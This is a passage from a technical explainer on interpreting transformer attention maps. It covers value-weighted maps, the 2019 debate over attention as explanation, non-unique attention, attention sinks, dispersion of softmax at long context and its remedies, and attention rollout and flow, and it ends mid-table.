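Part of the mismatch between Towell's faint maps and his model's accurate lookups may have nothing to do with memory size or depth. Because a map leaves out the vectors a head copies, weight and influence can come apart in a model of any size, even with only two positions:

| Position | Weight | Copied vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
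|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 |

Position 2 has a ninth of position 1's weight but contributes more than three times as much to the output because its value vector is much longer. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors.

But position 1 also affects the output indirectly, because the weights in a row must sum to 1. Deleting only its contribution changes the output slightly, from (0.09, 0.3) to (0, 0.3). Removing the position and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 changes the output to (0, 3), which is almost ten times as long as the original. Position 1 therefore adds little itself but keeps position 2's contribution small, so how much it matters depends on the intervention.

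### Weighing attention by what the head copies

An obvious remedy is to include the copied vector in the map. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing each weight α_ij with the length of the whole contribution:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j (plus any bias terms)

They applied this to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two positions with equal attention weights could differ in contribution by a factor of about 13.

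The new maps differed most from the attention maps at the separator token, which marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Earlier work had found that many heads put large weights on this token, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's copied vectors are short and tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two factors largely cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero.

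BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rarer a word was, the longer its copied vector tended to be (rank correlation 0.75). Attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency, so a map of weights alone would not show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to recover word alignments, the pairs of words that translate each other, from a German–English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with contribution lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. However, closer agreement with human alignments doesn't show that a map is faithful.

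The length of a contribution also doesn't show its direction. If a head receives (5, 0) from one position and (−5, 0) from another, both look important although they cancel exactly. A short contribution can also have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Value-weighted maps therefore need testing by intervention too.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate about attention weights began in 2019, mostly with recurrent networks rather than transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running state. In these models, a single attention layer averaged the states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

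Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They compared ranking words by attention with ranking them by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's input. On the binary classification tasks, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the average correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

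They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the model had attended to "waste". The adversarial weights favoured "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01.

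That tolerance is lenient when a model is confident. Moving a probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as no real change, even though the underlying logit falls from −4.6 to −6.9. The recurrent network also makes the result harder to interpret. Its state at "was" can contain information from the rest of the review, so attending to that state doesn't necessarily mean relying on the word itself.

One exception was the task of detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights did change the model's positive predictions. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of the diagnosis.

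Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's inputs by importance to the decision, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their main models attended to sentences. In 8 to 12% of documents, zeroing the most-attended sentence's weight changed the decision but zeroing a random sentence's weight didn't. The reverse happened in under 3%. In 84 to 90%, neither changed the decision.

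Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the documents. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which seems right for the models they tested.

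Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. They objected that choosing new weights separately for each text cuts attention off from the model that computes it. With 179 words in an average film review and a single number as output, it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. They proposed four tests:

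1. **Uniform weights.** Train the model with equal weights on all words. If it does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, so it can't tell us much about attention as an explanation.
2. **Random seeds.** Train the same model several times to see how much attention varies anyway. For negative diabetes cases, the weights varied a lot between seeds, which makes the adversarial weights there less surprising.
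3. **A simpler model.** Give the weights to a small network that sees each word separately, and check whether they help it.
4. **A trained adversary.** Train a whole second model to make the same predictions with different attention, so that one set of parameters has to work for every text.

The table below shows F1 scores from the first and third tests, with an adversary from the fourth. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

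| Task | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

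On two further tasks, which involved sorting news or forum posts by topic, uniform weights lowered the recurrent model's score by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks. On the remaining tasks, the learned weights helped the simple model, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anemia task.

The fourth test gave Jain and Wallace some support. Adversaries could match the original models' scores with substantially different attention, although the difference was smaller than with the weights Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. However, an adversary is a different model with different parameters, so each map could be accurate for its own model, and the adversary's existence alone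 doesn't refute either map.

The two sides disagreed more about what an explanation has to do than about the data. If an attention map has to predict the effects of interventions, Serrano and Smith's removal tests are the most direct evidence, and attention did only moderately well on them. The more modest defence, that attention provides one useful explanation, is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) applies it to attention over the sentences of a legal case, and tests the explanation by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

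### What carries over to transformers

Serrano and Smith say they didn't test multi-head attention or self-attention, the kinds that transformers use. This matters because a recurrent network moves information between words before attention is applied, so attention can end up contributing little. In a transformer, information can pass between positions only through attention.

Even so, the exact weights may not matter in a transformer. Uniform attention also moves information, and it was enough for the bracket models of Wen and colleagues. So the uniform-weights test is still useful, as long as one doesn't confuse making attention uniform with removing it.

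The numbers from 2019 don't carry over to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, the attention layer fed the final prediction directly, while a transformer head is one of many heads and MLPs whose outputs are summed. A language model also has to score every possible next token, and all those scores are harder to keep unchanged than one probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the attention weights had more effect on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles.

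Two of the problems carry over. The attention weights still leave out the copied vectors, and the vector at a position can still contain information from other positions, which matters more when there are many layers.

### Different weights, same output

A transformer head can produce exactly the same output from very different maps. Suppose it copies (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) from three positions:

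| Map | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Sharp | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The later layers receive the same vector either way. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but they can come arbitrarily close to these.

In this example, the third vector happens to lie halfway between the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that with enough positions, such overlaps are unavoidable. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the N copied vectors. A change δ to a row of attention weights has no effect on the output if

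δT = 0 and Σ_j δ_j = 0

The changes that satisfy δT = 0 form the left null space of T. The value vectors have d_v components, so T has rank at most d_v, and the two conditions give at most d_v + 1 independent equations for N unknowns. That leaves at least N − d_v − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Since softmax weights are positive, a small enough change keeps them positive.

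BERT's heads have a d_v of 64, so there are at least 63 such directions for a text of 128 tokens and at least 447 for one of 512. The number rises with memory size and doesn't depend on depth. But how far the weights can move depends on the row. In the example above, if all the weight were on position 1, no other map would give the same output, because no mixture of the other two vectors equals (1, 0).

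The queries and keys still determine a single map for each input. Non-uniqueness means that you can't work out the map from the head's output, and that some differences between maps have no effect on later layers. It doesn't mean that the head could have produced every alternative. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the size of the keys limits which tables of scores a head can produce, so it can't produce some of the alternatives. They still found that the weights can be non-unique.

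Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of each row that lies in the null space, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two became less similar as texts grew longer. BERT's large weights on the separator token in the middle layers mostly disappeared under effective attention, which fits the short vectors Kobayashi and colleagues found there.

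But effective attention removes only weight that has exactly no effect. In the two-position example at the start of this section, the copied vectors are independent, so position 1 keeps its effective attention of 0.9 even though it contributes very little. Effective attention can also be negative, which makes it hard to read as a share.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to solve this with a slightly different projection called efficient attention. It removes only changes that satisfy both conditions above, so each row still sums to 1. All maps that give the same output from the same copied vectors have the same efficient attention, which restores uniqueness. In classifiers like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter, replacing the original weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged.

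Efficient attention can be negative, contrary to another of Naim and Asher's claims. With the three copied vectors above, the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) become (0.76, −0.09, 0.33). So efficient attention isn't always a probability distribution, but the proof of uniqueness doesn't require it to be one.

A more basic problem with using efficient attention as an explanation is that it depends only on the head's output and the copied vectors, so different maps that produce the same output from those vectors become identical. The split and sharp maps above both become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). If the head put all its weight on position 3, efficient attention doesn't show it. It may be a good summary of what reaches the next layer, but it is a poor guide to where the head attends.

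### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that many heads give it a large share of their attention whatever the token is. The softmax helps explain why sinks exist, because it makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add can't set them all to zero. The head can instead put most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it.

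The sink works like position 1 in the opening example. If it takes 90% of the weight and contributes almost nothing, the other positions share the remaining 10%. Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 would make their contributions ten times as large. This may be partly why methods for processing long texts have to treat sink tokens specially, even though the tokens contribute so little.

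Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced the effect in a transformer with one layer, one head and one MLP, trained on character sequences that begin with a start token. After most characters, the next one follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character. After any of the three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

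At a trigger, the trained head attends to the preceding character, which is the one to copy. Guo and colleagues call the head active in this case. At any other character, the head attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector, and they call it dormant.

Removing the head left predictions after ordinary characters as good as before, but made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing. Removing the MLP made predictions after ordinary characters nearly random, while the model could still do much of the copying. The attention map is therefore a good explanation here, provided you read attention to the start token as a sign that the head is off.

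In this account, attention sinks form in two steps that reinforce each other. When the MLP already predicts the next character correctly, anything the head copies from earlier characters makes the prediction worse, so training shifts attention weight to the start token. Once the start token has most of the weight, its value vector becomes the main source of interference, so training shrinks that vector. This makes the start token an even better place to put weight.

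This account predicts that sinks won't form if the weights don't have to sum to 1. Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which can set all weights to zero, and the model learned the task without forming a sink. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the small model, but large models may also form sinks for other reasons.

Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, showed similar behaviour. One head in layer 16 mostly attended to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia text. A reader would therefore learn little about this head's function from its attention map on a Wikipedia article. The rows of that map would also have low entropy, so a head can attend sharply while having almost no effect on the model's predictions.

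### How many heads are inactive?

If dormant heads attend mostly to the first token, measuring that attention weight might identify them. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 scores based on attention weights, value vectors or the length of the head's output. For each input, they zeroed the outputs of the heads that a score marked as inactive, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

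When heads were selected by their attention weight on the first token, an average of 4.6% could be switched off while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original. When they were selected by the best of the other scores for each model, the average was 12.2%. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output vector divided by the average for its layer, which came first in 8 of the 14 models.

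| Model | Heads found by first-token weight | Heads found by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Using the average attention weight on the first token to identify inactive heads misses those that spread their attention over several positions with short value vectors, and it can mark heads as inactive when their output is still large. This score did especially badly in the OLMo-2 models. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.077. At that threshold the score no longer measures what it was meant to, because a head that gives 8% of its attention to the first token is hardly a sink.

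The 12.2% figure depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. It also uses whichever score worked best for each model on the same test, which probably makes it somewhat optimistic. The set of inactive heads changes with the input, so one can't permanently delete 12% of a model's heads on this evidence. Some heads that do nothing on multiple-choice questions may be active on other text, as the Llama 2 head is on code.

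## Why does attention spread out as the memory grows?

Softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so every extra position takes some weight from the others, even if its score is low. Suppose a head should read one position, the target, whose score is higher by Δ than the scores of n − 1 equal rivals. The target's weight is then

α = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

As the memory grows, the numerator stays the same and the denominator gets larger. To keep a weight of 0.9, the head needs e^Δ = 9(n − 1), or

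Δ = ln 9 + ln(n − 1)

| Positions (n) | Target's weight at Δ = 5 | Normalised entropy at Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 1.00 | 16.0 |

The lead therefore has to grow like ln n, by about 0.7 each time the memory doubles. Training on a larger memory can produce a larger lead, but a trained model's parameters don't change when its input gets longer.

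The target still has the highest weight in all three rows of the table, 148 times that of any other position. A heat map with colours scaled to its largest entry would therefore show the target clearly even at a million positions.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, proves that this lead is also enough when the rivals' scores differ, as long as every rival trails the target by at least Δ. The lead can be much larger than necessary, because positions that trail by a lot get very little weight. A million rivals that each trail the target by 20 take only about 0.2% of the weight in total.

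In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) therefore count the number of positions, N(t), that score within each distance t of the maximum. The critical multiplier for the scores is the largest value of ln N(t)/t. A much smaller multiplier leaves the top two weights almost equal, and a much larger one puts nearly all the weight on one position. When all the other positions score equally, the critical multiplier is ln n/Δ, which agrees with the formula above. For other score distributions, the multiplier must grow at a different rate. In Hayase and Karakida's tests, the language model Qwen-7B-Chat predicted texts longer than its training window best when the multiplier grew like (ln n)² or slightly faster. In a small model trained from scratch, the learned multiplier grew only like the square root of ln n.

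### When the scores are bounded

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a lemma about bounded scores. If all scores stay between two fixed values that are δ apart, every weight in a row of n positions lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^(δ)/n. Even the largest weight must therefore shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

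Their theorem extends this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary, continuous MLPs and softmax attention over all positions. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region. A continuous MLP maps that region to another bounded region, and attention only averages vectors, so it can't move them outside. Queries, keys and scores therefore stay bounded in every layer, however long the input is. For any ε > 0, once n exceeds e^δ/ε, no position gets a weight above ε.

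Attention can stay concentrated if the set of inputs is not finite. For example, the scoring rule of Dooley and colleagues uses each cell's position, so its scores have no lower limit and the addressed cell can keep nearly all the weight at any memory size.

How soon attention disperses depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, it averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. A head with the average spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. A head with the largest spread could still put 72% on one token in a million, if its spread stayed the same. Some heads may therefore never disperse at the context lengths people use.

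Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to output the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The model trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. With 16 items, its attention was sharp and its accuracy was 98.6%, averaged over ten training runs. On larger sets, the attention map became more uniform and accuracy fell to 94.3% with 64 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected by chance.

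Adding items in this experiment increases the number of rivals and also narrows the gap between the two highest priorities. The average gap is 1/(n + 1), which falls from 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. The lead Δ probably shrinks as well, and the head may give the wrong item the highest score. Sharpening the attention can't correct that error. This may be why the remedy that Veličković and colleagues tried, which sharpens a row according to its entropy, raised accuracy with 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

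Depth can make dispersion worse. If every position attends evenly to all the others, a head writes the same average to every position. This makes the positions' vectors more alike and narrows the spread of scores in the next layer. Without residual connections, one fully dispersed layer would make every later layer disperse too, but residual connections preserve each position's own vector, so later layers can amplify the remaining differences.

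### The N-back experiments

In the N-back task, which psychologists use to test working memory, people see a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N steps earlier. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained 50 transformers for each value of N on sequences of 24 letters. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP.

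During training, the attention map developed a stripe N positions from the diagonal. For larger N, attention entropy was higher and accuracy was lower. The model also tended to be more accurate at a given letter when it attended more to the letter N steps before it.

Gong and Zhang suggest that dispersed attention causes the decline, but their evidence is correlational. Accuracy and attention to the target both improve during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Gong and Zhang didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. Most of their larger variants, with up to two layers and four heads per layer, were over 95% accurate for every N, and their accuracy declined only slightly.

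Increasing N also doesn't increase the memory size, because every sequence has 24 letters. Each row therefore has the same number of positions, and the dilution formula predicts no change. A larger N may make the target harder to pick out in some other way, or the model may learn the task less well.

Gong later intervened on more than 700 one-layer models of this kind. Fixing their attention on the current letter and the target reduced performance to about chance. The head outputs a weighted average of letter vectors, and the linear readout can't determine from a fixed average whether two letters are equal. These models detect a match through changes in the attention weights, so they couldn't do the task with a map that always focused sharply on the two relevant letters. Sharpening their trained attention also reduced performance for N from 1 to 5. Adding a second layer and a residual stream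 stopped performance from declining as N grew, provided the model had a suitable position encoding.

Gong also tested 15 pretrained language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When a typical model missed a match, its most important heads still attended at least as much to the target as to either neighbour in 84 to 93% of cases, depending on N. This test is lenient, because a head passes even if it gives the target only 3% of its attention and each neighbour 2%. The result shows where attention peaks locally, but doesn't rule out attention being spread thinly across the whole row.

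The interventions are better evidence. Gong measured performance by d′, which is 0 at chance and rises as a model gets better at separating matches from non-matches. Sharpening the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the letter information at every position except the target raised it by 0.60. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was an exception to the attention result because its heads were off target on more than half of its missed matches. But removing the other letters' content still helped it much more than sharpening did. In these models, the main problem seems to be interference from other letters, which a sharper map wouldn't fix.

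### Retrieval from a million tokens

Document retrieval is a clearer case of failure as the memory itself grows. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained BlockSearch, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to find the document that answers a query. All the documents are in its context, each with a random four-digit code, and the model outputs the code of the right one. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

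The table below gives results on web search queries. The last two columns are for layer 19, where the model begins to settle on a code. The first of these gives the right document's share of attention in the six heads that carry the retrieval signal, and the second gives the length of that document's contribution relative to the layer's whole attention output.

| Documents | BlockSearch accuracy | Conventional retriever accuracy | Attention on right document | Relative length of its contribution |
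|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.823 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.478 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.102 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

As the memory grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the total vector that the layer added to the residual stream became only 36% shorter, but by then almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

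Some of the decline reflects a harder task. The conventional retriever compares the query with one vector per document and has no softmax over the whole collection, yet its accuracy also fell, to 20.2%. Dispersion could at most explain why BlockSearch's accuracy was so much lower.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to softmax dispersion, but their measurements only partly support this. The odds of attention landing on the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from a drop of 4.94 natural-log units in the right document's score relative to the rest. If only the number of documents had changed, the right document would have kept about 20% of the attention instead of 0.2%.

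The fall in score probably began in earlier layers. Each document in BlockSearch attends only to itself, so its keys are practically the same in a small collection as in a large one. The right document's highest score still dropped from 25.3 to 13.9, so the queries must have changed. They depend on what earlier layers retrieved from the collection. If those layers had already spread their attention over too many documents, they would have passed a worse query to layer 19. Dilution could build up with depth in this way, although figures from one layer can't confirm it.

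The ranking of documents also got worse. With 500 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 gave the right document the highest score for 98% of queries. With 10,000, this was true for only 8%. Dilution within a single head doesn't change the ranking, so it can't explain this drop, and rescaling the colours of these maps wouldn't make the right document stand out.

### Do the remedies make maps easier to read?

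One remedy is to multiply the scores by s·ln n, where s is a learned number. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, introduced this version, which changes the target's weight in the opening example to

α = n^(sΔ) / (n^(sΔ) + n − 1)

If sΔ is greater than 1, this weight approaches 1 as the memory grows. With s = 0.43 and Δ = 5, it is 0.96 at 16 positions and above 0.9999 at a million. The lemma does not apply to this method because the spread of the multiplied scores grows with n.

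Scaling the scores can make maps much easier to read. Nakanishi trained models on sequences of 1,024 tokens, then hid a seven-digit number in a text of 8,000 tokens. No head in the ordinary model gave the number much attention, whereas the model with scaled scores attended to it strongly and usually retrieved it. In BlockSearch, scaling improved the answers more than the map. With 10,000 documents, it raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%, but the right document still got only 2% of the attention in the retrieval heads.

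Entmax, a replacement for softmax, can give positions a weight of exactly zero. In the version that Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used, the weight of position j is

α_j = max(0, s_j/2 − τ)²

where s_j is its score and τ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. A target that leads all its rivals by at least 2 gets all the weight, at any memory size. With equal rivals and a smaller lead, its weight falls towards (Δ/2)² instead of zero.

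Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could retrieve a hidden item from longer texts. In the scaled version of entmax, each head also learns how its scores should change with ln n.

| Method | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with scores scaled by ln n | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
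| Entmax | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Scaled entmax | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Entmax makes an attention map easier to read because the positions it gives zero weight contribute nothing to the head's output, and their scores don't affect the other weights. If a head keeps k positions, its entropy can't exceed ln k, however long the text is. But ordinary entmax did almost as badly as softmax at 16,000 tokens, so a sparse map doesn't guarantee that the model has kept the right positions.

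A learned sink adds a constant to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights on the text can sum to less than one. It explicitly does the job that the first token does in models with attention sinks. A reader can then see from the row's total how much weight went to the sink. But the sink scales every weight in the row by the same factor, so the target's weight relative to the others doesn't change. In BlockSearch, training with a sink raised accuracy only to 2.5% with 10,000 documents, and switching the sink on or off during the test made almost no difference.

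Preselection removes most of the documents that compete for attention. Gollapudi and colleagues used the attention scores in layer 16 to choose 256 documents and let the later layers attend only to those. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose to 18.8%, close to the conventional retriever's 20.2%. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, it rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. The later maps have far fewer columns, which makes them easier to inspect, but a reader needs the scores from layer 16 to see why the model discarded the other 9,744 documents.

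### Diffuse attention with right and wrong answers

A diffuse map can come from a model that fails or from one that works well. The lookup of memory bits shows how this can happen within a single head. Suppose the head copies +1 from cells containing 1 and −1 from cells containing 0, and the sign of its output gives the answer. The target contributes its weight α. If the other bits are random, their contributions largely cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of (1 − α)/√(n − 1). The ratio of signal to noise is

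e^Δ / √(n − 1)

With Δ = 5, as in the first table, the results are:

| Memory cells | Weight on the right cell | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | Over 99.999% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 56% |

With 1,024 cells, the head puts 87% of its weight on the wrong cells and still almost always gives the right answer. To keep accuracy at 99.9%, the right cell's lead, Δ, has to grow only like ½ ln n, half as fast as it must grow to keep 90% of the weight on that cell. At a million cells, a lead of about 8 is enough for this accuracy, although the right cell then has just 0.3% of the weight.

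This relies on the other bits cancelling. If the target contains 1 and nearly all the other cells contain 0, the head with 1,024 cells gives the wrong answer. To fix this, a second head with uniform attention could compute the average of the memory, and a later layer could subtract it.

The theorem of Veličković and colleagues doesn't rule out such solutions at ordinary memory sizes. In their proof, dispersion forces an error only once the target's weight is too small for the model's number format to register. With Δ = 5 and 32-bit numbers, that takes more than a billion positions. Their trained model failed much earlier, perhaps because the layers after its attention head never learned to use such a faint signal.

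The theorem also concerns a fixed model given longer and longer inputs. It doesn't limit how sharp attention can be at any particular memory size, since training can increase the spread of scores. It is therefore more relevant to failures on inputs longer than those used in training than to Towell's three-layer pointer model, which was trained on the larger memory and answered correctly with mostly diffuse maps. That model may have needed only a somewhat higher score for the relevant item than for the others, and once its answers were right, further training would have done little to sharpen its attention.

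One can test whether dispersion is limiting a model by multiplying the scores in the relevant heads by a number slightly above 1. If the target has the highest score and accuracy improves, the attention was probably too diffuse. If accuracy doesn't improve, either the model could already use the diffuse weights or its errors have another cause, such as the interference Gong found.

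## What does a map say about the input once many layers have mixed it?

Depth also makes attention maps harder to interpret, even when attention is sharp. A map in layer 10 has one column per position, usually labelled with the input token at that position. But a head reads the residual stream, to which nine earlier attention blocks have already added information from other positions. A weight of 0.8 in the column labelled "cabinets" is therefore a weight on a vector that started out as "cabinets" but may now contain information from much of the sentence.

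Mixing matters even with two layers. An induction head attends to R because the first layer has recorded at R's position that the previous token was K, so the label R doesn't explain the match. In models that generate text, only the first position stays unmixed, because it can attend only to itself.

### How much of a token stays at its position

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT, on texts with an average of 58 tokens. For the vector e_j at position j in some layer, they calculated how strongly it responds to small changes in each input vector x_i, and turned the results into shares:

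c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would have a share of 1.7%. After the last layer, a typical token's share at its own position is still about six times that. These shares measure sensitivity, though, and a vector can be insensitive to a token and still identify it. Brunner and colleagues tested identification separately by training a linear map from a layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picking the closest token in the same text. This recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer. Without the trained map, the closest token was usually correct up to layer 4, and then less and less often.

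A column label in an attention map usually identifies the token a position started from, and the position still contains information about that token. But the label is a poor guide to what a head reads from the position, because the head may use information that an earlier layer added.

Attention maps describe a head's immediate inputs well. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared each head's attention weights with the same kind of gradient shares, calculated for the vectors that enter the head. The correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of BERT's heads. Heads in the early layers mostly attend to earlier positions and heads in the later layers mostly to later ones. But when they traced the shares back to the original tokens, the tokens before and after a position contributed about equally from about layer 4 on. The later positions already contained earlier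 context, which offset the shift in attention.

### Rollout and flow

If each map describes one step accurately, combining the maps might trace information back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. They trained a 6-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "The key to the cabinets …". Its attention weights were almost uniform above layer 3. Abnar explains in a blog post that the earlier layers were more informative for this sentence, with the verb's position attending mostly to "key" in layer 1, and the position that gives the answer attending mostly to the verb's position in layer 3.

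**Attention rollout** averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

As an example, take three positions ("key", "cabinets" and a blank for the verb) and two layers with one head each. The layer 1 map, rounded, is:

| Attending position | key | cabinets | blank |
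|---|---|---|---|
| key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cabinets | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| blank | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

In layer 2, the blank attends to the three positions with weights (0.2, 0.8, 0). Mixing with the identity turns this row into (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), and the three rows of layer 1 into (1, 0, 0), (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The rollout for the blank is then

0.1·(1, 0, 0) + 0.4·(0.45, 0.55, 0) + 0.5·(0.2, 0, 0.8) = (0.38, 0.22, 0.40)

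**Attention flow** uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as pipe capacities. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the blank. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "key" gets 0.1 directly, 0.4 through "cabinets" and 0.2 through the blank's own position.

| Input token | Layer 2 map | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
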